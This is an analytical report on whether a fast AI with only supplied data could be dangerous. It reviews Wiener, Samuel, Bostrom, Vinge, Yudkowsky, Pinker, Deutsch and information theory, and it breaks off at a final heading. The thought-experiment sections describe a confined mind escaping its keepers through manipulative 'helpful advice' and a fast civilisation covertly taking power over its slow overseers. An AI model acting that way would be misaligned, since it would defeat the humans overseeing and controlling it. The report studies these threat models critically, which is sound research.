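# Can an AI that has only the information it is given be dangerous through speed alone?

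## The question, and what "speed" and "given information" mean

This report asks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has only the data people give it could do serious harm through speed alone. The system works through the data far faster than people could and returns a result. It has no cameras, machinery, laboratory or internet connection, whereas many accounts of dangerous AI assume a system with at least one of these. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised a version of the question in the journal *Science* in May 1960. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, answered him there that September.

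### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against what he called the attitude of the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and that they can therefore always step in and change what it does. As evidence that machines can be original, he described IBM programs that played checkers and used the record of earlier games to adjust how much weight they gave to factors the programmer had listed, such as the number of pieces or their mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the programs could beat the person who had written them.

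Wiener's other argument applies even to a machine with no originality. He pointed out that even if a machine did not exceed human intelligence in any respect, it would still work much faster within its range. People might then understand what it was doing only long after it had finished, when their criticism could no longer prevent any harm. He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver has seen it and reacted.

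Wiener described human control as a feedback process in which a person acts, observes the result and corrects. An off switch is therefore not enough, because somebody has to know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles may be sound but send back no signal of their position, so the patient cannot stand. If a machine processes its incoming data faster than anyone can match, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does not run at electronic speed, but its production line is still faster than the owner's information. Wiener added that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales,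 whichever is faster.

Samuel was an awkward opponent for Wiener because he had built learning machines himself. *Arthur Samuel*, an appreciation of his career, credits him with the best work of the period on getting computers to learn from experience, which he did with checkers. The IBM program that beat its programmer was very probably his. He still denied that anything new had come out of it. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. It has no will, and unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on old alarms about technology, gives a version of that sentence that includes the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel held that any intentions the machine seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer set.

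Much of the argument depends on what "put in" means. The axioms of geometry contain every theorem in the sense that the theorems follow from them, yet people took centuries to find many of them. Samuel's subsidiary intentions are similar. His rules determined how the program would play, but he could still lose to it, if Wiener's report is right. Even if Samuel was wholly right about where a machine's aims come from, the bottle factory example still holds, because that machine does exactly what its owner told it to do.

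Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) found in Wiener's later writing "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". By then he considered computers a million times as fast as the brain, and he thought that recent progress would have alarmed Wiener even more, but he still judged the fears largely unjustified. He thought the automatic factory had been slow to arrive because most people in the early 1950s, Wiener included, had not appreciated how hard it would be to connect a computer to the real world. Even menial factory work depends on vision, which raw speed had not supplied. Wiener told the interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" about what machines can and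 cannot do. Neither man seems to have noticed how close this was to Samuel's complaint that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings.

### Degrees of given information

Wiener's machine had incoming data, but he did not say how much or who chose it, and the question depends on both. A system has bounded input if it receives only data that people supply and cannot gather its own, though systems can meet this condition to different degrees.

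In the strictest case, the system has only its training data and the question it is asked. For a present-day language model, that is still an enormous amount of information, though it stops at a certain date. In a looser case, the system can ask for more, which gives it some influence over what it learns, but each request has to wait for a person, who can refuse it. With a live feed, such as market prices or hospital readings, people choose the source once but not each item it delivers. If the system's output affects what the feed measures, the feed will also include the results, so the system can learn by trial and error without asking for anything. The loosest case is free access to networks. A system that can search, download and write to other machines gathers its own data, so its input is effectively unbounded. The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents reached outside systems involved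 network access, so they do not test what a system with bounded input could do.

A system with limited input can still influence people. Even if it can only print text, it affects whoever reads the text. The confined fast thinker in the writer Vernor Vinge's thought experiment has this means of influence.

### Serial speed, throughput and speed superintelligence

"Fast" can refer to serial speed or throughput. Serial speed is how fast one copy of a system carries out a chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Throughput is how much work all copies of the system finish in a given time. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reported that a single session of that model ran at 848 tokens a second on one Nvidia rack, up from 596 about a month earlier. A token is the unit in which language models read and write, a short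 word or a piece of a longer one. The session's rate measures serial speed, and the article warned that it is not the rack's combined output, which would be throughput.

Adding machines increases throughput, but it does much less to speed up a chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The ten people do far better if a job splits into independent parts, apart from any time they lose coordinating. Serial speed now matters commercially because models work as agents. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse*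 explains that an agent plans, executes, checks and corrects, and that the delays add up because each call to the model waits for the previous one to finish.

Bostrom called the extreme case a speed superintelligence, which the reference entry *speed superintelligence* describes as able to do "what a typical human mind can do, but much faster". He distinguished it from collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds work together, and from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. His simplest example is a computer emulation of a human brain. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of an emulation that, at 10,000 times human speed, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working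 day. If a friend drops a teacup, the mind at 10,000 times speed watches it fall towards the carpet for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter would be more accurate.) Thinking faster does not make the cup fall sooner, and a thesis that needed an experiment would likewise have to wait for the experiment. Such a wait is the slowest step of the process, and speeding up the other steps does not shorten it.

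Bostrom's definition requires the full range of human mental abilities as well as speed. Calculators are fast but lack that range, so their harmlessness is poor evidence about such a system. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* lists the argument from calculators among those that hardly merit refutation. Wilks (2019) raised a better objection, doubting that speed itself has much to do with intelligence, because enough parallel machines can always provide more of it, whereas recognising a pattern depends on a large, well-indexed memory. He may well be right about memory, but his point about parallel machines holds only for throughput, because an extra machine cannot start a step before its input exists.

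### How fast current models read and write

Language models read much faster than they write. They can process input tokens in parallel but have to generate output one token at a time, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI sent long prompts to several models and timed how long the first token of the reply took to arrive. For a prompt of about 850,000 tokens, its fitted curves give a wait of 15.14 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 17.43 seconds for GPT-6 Sol. A person reading 250 words a minute, the speed Book Reading Time assumes, would take 5 hours and 45 minutes to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

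Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed an output speed of 83 tokens a second for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the top-ranked model at the end of October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at their highest settings, ran at 97 and 79. Special hardware is much faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reported up to 750 tokens a second for a service that OpenAI was then offering to selected customers. The comparison below assumes that four tokens make about three English words and that a person types 40 words a minute.

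| Task | Model | Person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 850,000 tokens (about 640,000 words) | 15 seconds (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 42.5 hours | about 10,000 |
| Writing, top-ranked model | 3,700 words a minute (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 40 words a minute | about 90 |
| Writing, fastest service for GPT-5.6 Sol | 34,000 words a minute | 40 words a minute | about 850 |

The reading ratio happens to match Bostrom's 10,000, but the match means little, because Epoch AI's test timed only how quickly the models took in the text. Its prompts told them not to think or analyse and to answer with just "OK". A person who spent 42 hours on the same pages would have done some thinking about them while reading.

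Words per second of output is no better as a measure of thought. Reasoning models work through a problem before they begin to answer, and better answers tend to need more of this work. At its low setting, GPT-6 Astra starts its answer after about 2 seconds and scores 43 on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis. At its maximum setting it scores 57 but takes 237 seconds to start, although its tokens then come out slightly faster. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum takes nearly eleven minutes to start. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists time per task separately from output speed. Typing speed is a poor measure of human thought too, since a mathematician may write one line after a week's work. A fair comparison would time a person and a model on the same task at the same quality. The ratio would differ from task to task, and Bostrom's definition would require it to be large for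 nearly all of them.

### The two claims, and what would count as a serious threat

Wiener's article contains two worries that are easy to confuse. The inference claim is that fast processing of fixed data can yield new and dangerous knowledge. The outpacing claim is that a fast system can leave people too little time to understand, check or respond. Either can be true without the other. The bottle factory ruins its owner without discovering anything. A system that worked out a new poison from old chemistry journals would outpace nobody if it then waited a year for a committee to review the result. Samuel's "nothing comes out" is an argument against the inference claim only, so the outpacing claim could be true even if he was right.

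The inference claim depends on what limits the growth of knowledge. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that preceded the book, Bostrom (2009) suggested that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting the rate at which civilisation develops. If he is right, a much faster thinker should discover a great deal from records people already have. If the main limit is a shortage of observations, it would finish analysing those records early and then have to wait for new observations.

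The outpacing claim depends largely on whether a person must approve a system's output before it takes effect. Under human gatekeeping, the output has no effect until someone approves it, however quickly the system produced it. Help Net Security describes this kind of gatekeeping at OpenAI, where the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol reads logs and helps prepare fixes during technical incidents while engineers remain responsible for judgement and deployment. Under direct authority to act, the output takes effect without approval, as with the automated trading in some market crashes. A system with that authority can finish acting before anyone notices, like Wiener's car.

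Speed lengthens the queue at a gate. One copy of Gemini 4 Carbon, writing without pause at 83 tokens a second, would produce about 5.4 million words a day. Reading them once at 250 words a minute would take 45 people a full eight-hour day, not counting the time needed to check whether the words are true. The reviewers can let the queue grow and lose much of the benefit of using the machine, or they can approve things they have not understood.

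"Dangerous" can also refer to three levels of harm, and Wiener had an example of each. A costly accident is harm that people can pay for and put right, as in the bottle factory. A disaster kills many people, or destroys something that a society cannot readily rebuild, but leaves people in charge of what happens next. Wiener's example is a learning machine that controls the weapons in a push-button war. It has trained on a war game with badly chosen rules, so it wins on points but the nation does not survive. Permanent loss of human control means that people can never again stop or redirect the system. His example is the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate mankind, which Wiener thought was drawing nearer.

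Wiener's argument depends less on speed as the stakes rise. The bottle factory example requires only that information reach the owner late. The war machine example requires that the machine have weapons and the authority to fire them. For Butler's prediction, Wiener relied on machines that operate at "a higher and higher psychological level", which is a claim about how well they think rather than how fast.

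## Thought experiments about a fast mind with little information

Wiener described the fast machine from the viewpoint of people who could not keep up with it. In 1993 the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked his readers to imagine being the machine. Later writers used similar thought experiments, some to argue that speed is dangerous and others to argue that it is not. Nobody can run most of these experiments. They are useful mainly for identifying what else, besides speed, must be true for their conclusions to follow.

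### A confined thinker and its slow keepers

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, held that people could confine a superhuman machine, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes with only limited data access to the outside, where their masters thought a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that the prisoner would come up with a way to escape within a few years of his own time. In an earlier version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium in March 1993, the prisoner thinks of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

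The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People confine a mind of ordinary human ability, but they read what it sends out.
2. The mind thinks a million times faster than they do.
3. A person in that position would find a way out within several years.
4. Therefore the mind escapes within minutes of the keepers' time.

Vinge's argument depends mostly on the claim that a person would find a way out, which he supported only with his own confidence. The prisoner's speed also helps him less than it first seems to. Ten years for the prisoner last 5 minutes and 16 seconds for the keepers. In that time, a keeper who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 1,300 words, so the prisoner has nearly three days to choose each word. But a reply that takes the keeper ten seconds takes almost four months to reach the prisoner. Although he can prepare a message with great care, he learns how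 people react to it only at their pace, so a plan that needs several rounds of trial and error with the keepers will go slowly for everyone.

The keepers can also lengthen the wait by reading only one page a day, which leaves the prisoner more than 2,700 years between pages. Vinge expected such a mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", and three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the mind.

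Vinge also assumed that the prisoner wants to leave, which is a safe assumption about a person locked in a house but not about every machine. The prisoner escapes only if his human gatekeepers follow his helpful advice without foreseeing its consequences. That could well happen, and extra time to think makes it more likely, but his escape would still depend on a failure of their judgement.

### What speed would do for a dog

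Vinge called a fast human-like mind, such as his prisoner, "weak superhumanity", and did not think it was the important case. He expected "strong superhumanity" to be profoundly different from a human-equivalent mind with a higher clock speed. To illustrate this, he imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The symposium version adds that a dog mind might do something different if someone "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up, which would change its design.

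The examples of the dog and the prisoner appear in the same paragraph, and they are consistent because speed helps a mind do faster what it can already do. A person who can plan an escape could plan it sooner by thinking faster, but a dog that will never understand a lock gains nothing from a thousand years in front of it.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, because speed alone does not give a mind the intelligence it lacks. He was responding to the claim that silicon's speed advantage over brain tissue supports the singularity, the idea that machines will redesign themselves and become more intelligent at an exponential rate. Walsh also doubted that a higher clock speed could replace the many years of experience and training on which human intelligence partly depends. He still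 expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but without runaway growth.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that an experiment is better evidence than intuition. He pointed out that people have trained animals to use sign language and do some basic arithmetic, and that teachers with better methods and more time have taught complex skills to people others had given up on. He thought a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training. Yampolskiy responded to the objection that a dog lacks the necessary brain structures by saying that some people who are missing most of their brain have near-normal abilities. He also compared the dog to the Intel 286, an early processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if sped up. He noted that most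 intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher.

He is right that nobody has tried it, and he says the matter will remain speculation until someone can simulate a dog accurately. His comparison with the processor is weaker, because a faster 286 can recognise speech only because a programmer has written the software for it, and the dispute is about whether a dog's brain contains anything comparable. The thousands of years of training also change the experiment, since a trainer would keep giving the dog new information, while Vinge's dog had only its own life to learn from.

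The dispute matters less for a system that already does much of what people do. Unlike the dog, a language model that writes working programs can already do the task, so running it faster will produce more programs sooner.

### A civilisation that receives one bit a second

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, reversed the roles in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, on the website Read the Sequences. Humanity is the fast mind, and aliens are its keepers. Each second, one star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People read bright and dim as the two binary digits, so they receive one bit a second. The stars stop changing after about a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived. The bits form a picture 512 cells wide and 256 high, with 32 bits per cell.

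The next picture comes ten years later. By then, the world's scientists have narrowed their theories to two. Either the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to fixed rules. To check their theories, they show the first 32 rows to students who have never seen the rest, then test the students' models on the other 224. The first 128 bits of the second picture fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third picture forces a major revision of the laws of motion, but the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

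People become fairly sure that their universe is a simulation on the senders' computer. A million years later, the senders explain how to reply. Humanity eventually gains access to the senders' network, gets one of the senders to do physical work for it without knowing why, and acquires power over the senders' world before they suspect anything. All of this takes half a billion years for humanity and three days for the senders.

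Half a billion years in three days is a speed ratio of about 61 billion to one, some 61,000 times greater than the ratio between Vinge's prisoner and his keepers. At that ratio, the other times in the story convert as follows:

| Event | Time for humanity | Time for the senders |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between pictures | 10 years | 5 thousandths of a second |
| Wait before the senders explain how to reply | 1 million years | 9 minutes |
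| Learning the senders' psychology and getting network access | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
| The whole story | 500 million years | 3 days |

To the senders, the pictures are a video at about 190 frames a second. If the pictures kept coming every ten years, a million years of them would total about 52 gigabytes, so humanity has little information only relative to the time it has to study it.

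Yudkowsky also gives humanity several advantages besides speed. The average person in the story has an IQ of 140 on our scale, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The senders are much less intelligent, and Yudkowsky suggests that their Einsteins might be at the level of our undergraduates. He writes in the closing line that the senders lost because humanity was "smarter than them, and thought faster". Almost all of Earth's brainpower works on the first message. Later, humanity reads the senders' physics papers and learns more from their experiments than they did themselves. By then it is no longer limited to the information it is given, because it can choose what to read on the senders' network. It also needs somebody outside to do the physical work.

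The number of minds in this thought experiment matters less than their serial speed, which is how quickly they can do work that has to be done in sequence. For most of the half billion years, a crew of nine runs the Earth while everyone else lies frozen. Nine people working for 500 million years do 4.5 billion years of work. The eight billion people now alive live through more than that in a single year, though few of them are supergeniuses and they are not all working on one problem. The crew's advantage is not the total amount of work but that its members can build on one another's results for millions of years before the senders have finished a conversation.

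Yudkowsky's own moral was about evidence, and it includes a claim about how much physics a superintelligence could infer from a few video frames of a falling apple. Members of the forum LessWrong tried the decoding part of the story. In *Contest An Alien Message*, the organiser posted an unexplained binary file and gave everyone two weeks to work out together what process had produced it. The file held 2,095 numbers, generated by a short program. The program started with three numbers and repeatedly took the next two in line, x and y, and added xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end. If either x or y was too large, it instead halved x and put it back in the queue.

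One member posted a complete solution after two days and confirmed it with a program that reproduced the file exactly. In *Alien Message Contest Solution*, the organiser counted the result as some evidence that intelligence can make sense of strange but structured data, but admitted that the puzzle had been too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, which one participant had recognised early on, and the file contained every step of the process rather than a few measurements of a larger system. A participant who doubted Yudkowsky's story complained that his argument had specifically excluded such simple encodings. The contest is modest evidence that able people can learn a lot from a small file when they already know how such files are written. It provides very little evidence about speed, because the solvers succeeded by sharing ideas at ordinary human speed.

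### Waiting for the world

The people in Yudkowsky's story wait ten years for each picture. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter in a 2019 book of essays on AI, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that any real intelligence would face similar waits. He reasoned that knowledge comes from proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and that these tests can go no faster than events in the physical world. He concluded that a machine cannot gain knowledge simply by "running an algorithm faster and faster". Reading the whole internet would not help, he added, because it holds a finite amount of data, while there are infinitely many things to know.

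Pinker gave a more concrete example in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation recorded by Walker. Finding out whether a treatment works requires a randomised trial, which can't finish until the patients have had time to respond. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford who founded the theory of quantum computing, agreed. He said a machine would need experiments to improve its own hardware, and that these "can't be done instantaneously, no matter how fast it thinks". He considered runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the case for AI doom.

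This is a good argument against a machine that shuts itself away and emerges knowing everything, but a weaker one against a machine that makes a few important discoveries, because the necessary test may already be in the records. The scientists in Yudkowsky's story test their theories on rows of the picture that nobody has shown to the students. A real system could likewise propose an explanation using half of an archive and check it against the other half without waiting. How often that works depends on what the archive contains. The argument also doesn't affect the outpacing claim, because a machine can do harm quickly with knowledge it already has.

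Pinker also objected that fears of AI confuse intelligence with motivation, since a machine that is good at reaching goals need not have the goal of dominating anyone. This applies directly to Vinge's prisoner, who wants to escape because Vinge put a human being in the house. Pinker's other objection was that without human cooperation even a malevolent AI would remain an "impotent brain in a vat". Vinge and Yudkowsky could accept that, because the machine in each of their stories gets the cooperation it needs. They disagree with Pinker about how hard that cooperation would be to get, which depends only partly on speed.

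He described AI systems as limited to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning. This part of his essay is out of date, because reasoning models now work through problems step by step, though they still cannot speed up a clinical trial.

### Whether people can speed up too

Deutsch had an objection of his own, and it is the most ambitious of them all. He was writing about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, by which he meant a program that can create explanations as people do. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, called it "a fallacy" to think that AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware. His reasoning was roughly this:

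1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other, if it has enough time and memory.
3. Human brains are computers of this kind, so they can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
4. Technology can remove those limits for people as well as for machines.
5. Therefore better hardware gives AGIs no special advantage.

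David Deutsch noted that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to make their own thinking just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the speed and memory of human brains so easily.

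Patel's doubt seems well founded. Writing lets people remember more, and a calculator does arithmetic for them, but neither makes a person understand a page a thousand times faster. Deutsch's argument is about what is possible in principle, but even if a technology that did so were possible, the danger would depend on whether people had it in time. If fast machines came twenty years before fast people, the outpacing claim could be true for those twenty years.

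A commenter on the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objected that being able to carry out a computation does not amount to understanding it. He wrote that as a small child he could have learned every symbol manipulation that a computer performs without having any idea why he was doing it. Deutsch could reply that a child who follows rules is only the hardware, and that understanding comes from the right software. But people would then need to acquire that software, and Deutsch's argument does not show how long this would take.

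Deutsch's position is consistent with the fast dog thought experiment. He told Patel that animals run very sophisticated inherited programs that involve no creativity, so a sped-up dog would run the same programs faster. He thought an ape might be given a fully human intellect, but only through intricate changes to its neurons. On this view, the difference between a dog and a person is mostly software, and speed is very important only among minds that can create explanations.

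Speed may matter more for those minds than Deutsch allowed. If an AGI can differ from a person only in speed and memory, then any advantage it has over people must come from speed or memory. Deutsch inferred that people can catch up, but someone who doubts this would infer that speed and memory are the things to worry about.

He also gave Pinker an example that is relevant to limiting a machine's information, though he meant it as an argument against limiting its ideas. In 1900, nobody looking for a new source of electricity would have expected to find it in the uranium atom. A machine built then that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, however hard it worked. The same would be true of a machine that could think about anything but lacked the relevant measurements, which its owners would not have known to give it.

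### Events too fast to steer

The arguments so far are about a single mind. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart made a broader one in 2024 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* has four premises:

1. AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change gives people less control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
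3. Events could come to move so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by their standards.

They conclude that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. They also list five counterarguments.

The claim about rapid change covers four possibilities. AI systems may act much faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may arrive faster than comparable technologies did in the past, AI may produce other technologies such as weapons faster, and society may change faster as a result. Only the first concerns how fast a system runs. The other three concern the pace of events, which a system with bounded input affects only if people use what it produces. One listed counterargument is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies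 have.

AI Impacts use a car, as Wiener did, to explain why control takes time. Even perfect brakes are not enough if the driver has no time to use them. Their idea of control includes noticing problems while they are small, preparing for them and understanding a situation before responding. They quote the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that if highly capable systems follow soon after the first serious warning signs, people will have less time to take those signs into account in their decisions. But they also note that deliberate steering may not matter much to whether civilisations survive. If survival has depended more on luck, or on millions of small adjustments that nobody planned, losing the ability to steer would matter less.

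If machines need human approval to act, events move only as fast as people approve them. The premise that people drop out of events altogether can be true only if people give machines direct authority to act, or approve so quickly that their approval means nothing.

One counterargument is that AI will probably help people detect and respond to risks faster, even as new risks arrive faster. If both sides of a contest become a thousand times faster, the defenders may be no worse off than before. But they can keep up only if their systems also act without waiting for a person. Faster defence therefore makes disaster less likely by giving up some of the human involvement that the argument about speed is meant to protect. People who mainly fear disaster have more reason to welcome it than people who mainly fear losing human control.

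The last premise, that a future without human involvement would be bad, depends less on speed than on the fast systems' aims and how well people have tested them. An airbag inflates before the driver can decide anything, and drivers are glad of it because it does what they would have wanted.

Two counterarguments remain, and both apply to the case as a whole. One is that the destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so the burden of proof should be high. This is reasonable, but the case also supports worry about smaller catastrophes, and the objection does not apply to those. The other is that the argument would justify worry about many technologies, and it is unclear whether those are the ones that deserve it. A defender could answer that the telegraph carried people's decisions faster, while AI can also make the decisions. That is a fair answer, but it relies on AI's abilities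 as well as its speed.

### Speed alone, or greater intelligence as well

One way to sort these arguments is to ask whether the conclusion still follows if a mind has ordinary human ability and only its speed changes. Vinge's prisoner passes this test because he is an ordinary person who thinks faster, though he still needs keepers who will act on his advice. The part of the AI Impacts argument about systems that act faster than the people they replace also passes, and it requires only speed and the authority to act, not even human ability. The part about new weapons requires a system that can invent them.

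"That Alien Message" does not show that speed alone is enough, because Yudkowsky also made humanity cleverer than the senders and gave it their research papers and a helper. Ordinary people with the same half a billion years might have succeeded too, but the story gives no reason to think so. Vinge's strong superhumanity also involves more than speed, since it means greater intelligence by definition.

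Walsh argues that speed cannot give a mind abilities it lacks, and Pinker argues that it cannot supply observations nobody has made. Neither objection applies to a fast mind that has human abilities and happens to have the right data. Deutsch would reject these thought experiments altogether, because he thinks no mind can surpass a human one except in speed and memory.

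## What can and cannot be worked out from fixed data

Pinker's point that speed cannot supply observations nobody has made has an exact counterpart in information theory, the mathematical study of how much one thing reveals about another. Under this theory, a fixed set of data limits what any thinker can learn about the world, however fast it thinks. Speed still matters because it affects how close a particular thinker can get to that limit before a deadline, which the theory does not cover.

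### How many bits it takes to tell theories apart

Suppose there are eight equally likely theories and exactly one is true. A yes-or-no question can at best split them into four and four, so finding the true one by halving takes three answers. Someone who asks "Is it theory 3?" may finish at once, but seven times in eight the answer removes only one theory. In general, finding the true one among N equally likely theories takes at least log2 N bits on average, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A million theories take about 20 bits and a billion take about 30.

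Yudkowsky accepts this limit. In the essay part of his story on Read the Sequences, he writes that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with. He objects only to the assumption that the limit must be low because it exists. In principle, the aliens' first picture contains enough bits to single out one hypothesis from a set so large that its size is a number with more than 1.2 million digits.

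But log2 N bits is only a minimum, and even a large file can provide less information than that about which hypothesis is true if its contents would look the same under all of them. A fact is identifiable if the available data can distinguish it from its alternatives, and some facts are not identifiable however much data of the same kind arrives. For example, planetary orbits depend on the gravitational constant multiplied by the masses of the bodies, so doubling the constant and halving every mass would leave the orbits unchanged. Astronomers could watch the planets for centuries and learn that product very precisely without learning either number. Separating them required a laboratory experiment, in which Henry Cavendish measured the pull between lead balls of known mass.

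*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes the same difficulty in present-day physics. Certain combinations of cosmological quantities produce nearly identical observations, and machine learning cannot tell them apart without additional measurements or strong prior assumptions. It also notes that larger models cannot recover what a detector never recorded. If the detector's resolution leaves a 5% uncertainty in a result, using better software to reduce the statistical error to 0.1% gains nothing.

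### Why computation adds no information about the world

The general form of this limit is the data processing inequality. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the data people supply and Z the machine's answer. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If X affects Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

The proof is short:

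1. Y and Z together provide I(X;Y) bits about X, plus whatever Z adds for someone who already knows Y.
2. Z adds nothing, because the machine made it from Y alone, perhaps with random numbers that have no connection with X.
3. Counted in the other order, Y and Z provide I(X;Z) bits, plus whatever Y adds for someone who already knows Z, which cannot be less than zero.
4. Both counts give the same total, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

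If a blood test provides 0.3 bits about whether a patient has a disease, a computer that studies the result for a million years can still get at most 0.3 bits from it. The proof makes no assumptions about time or intelligence, so this limit applies equally to a clerk and a superintelligence. It also applies to making new training examples by altering existing ones. Grosso and colleagues explain that rotating pictures of galaxies can help a model learn but provides no new evidence about galaxies.

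This is close to Samuel's claim that a machine outputs only what people have put into it, which is true of information about the outside world. But Y includes everything the machine has received, such as its training data and whatever its designers built into it. For a language model, that includes a large part of what people have written down.

### Information that is present but out of reach

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Anyone who knows the number already has all the information needed to find the primes, so by the standard measure, finding them adds no information. The same is true of the 600-digit products used in encryption, which are useful because they are so hard to factor. It is also true of the theorems that follow from the axioms of geometry. Standard information theory leaves out the work of finding such answers because it assumes unlimited computing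 power.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information that does not assume the observer has unlimited computing power. They start with a set V of prediction methods the observer can use. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown quantity, and its score is worse the less probability it gives to the true value. The V-information in some data is how much the best available score improves when the observer can see the data. If V contains every possible method, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

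Under this measure, computation can create usable information. If V contains ordinary ways of reading English, an encrypted message holds almost no usable information about an enemy's plans. The decrypted message may hold a lot, although decryption adds nothing to the total information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that data can contain a lot of information in total but very little that can be used by a linear predictor, which only adds up its inputs with fixed weights. For a simpler example, suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The positions determine whether the lamp is on, but no weighted sum of them predicts it better than a coin toss. A small calculation, checking whether the positions differ, predicts it perfectly.

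*Computational relative entropy* (2025) extends the idea to quantum physics. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the difference between two quantum states can be infinite by the usual measure but zero by the measure for an observer with limited computing power.

Speed enlarges V, because a faster machine can run more methods before a deadline. Its best prediction therefore never gets worse and may get much better. It can approach, but not beat, the prediction that unlimited computing would give.

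How much it improves depends on the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, one gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the program's length and the bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of that program is called epiplexity, and it measures the structure an observer with time T can learn. The remaining bits look like noise to that observer, even if someone with more time could explain them.

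They tested the measure on cellular automata, using rows of 64 cells, each on or off. They applied a fixed rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 was so simple that the models soon learned it completely. Rule 54 produced complicated patterns, and the models kept improving as they received more computation. With rule 30, they made no progress at all, even with more computation. All three rules are equally short, and each fully determines the final row, so a computer with unlimited power could predict all three equally well.

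Estimating epiplexity requires training models on the data, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) reports that both current methods take too much computation to guide training directly. An archive's owners therefore cannot easily find out in advance what a much faster machine would learn from it.

### More thought or more data

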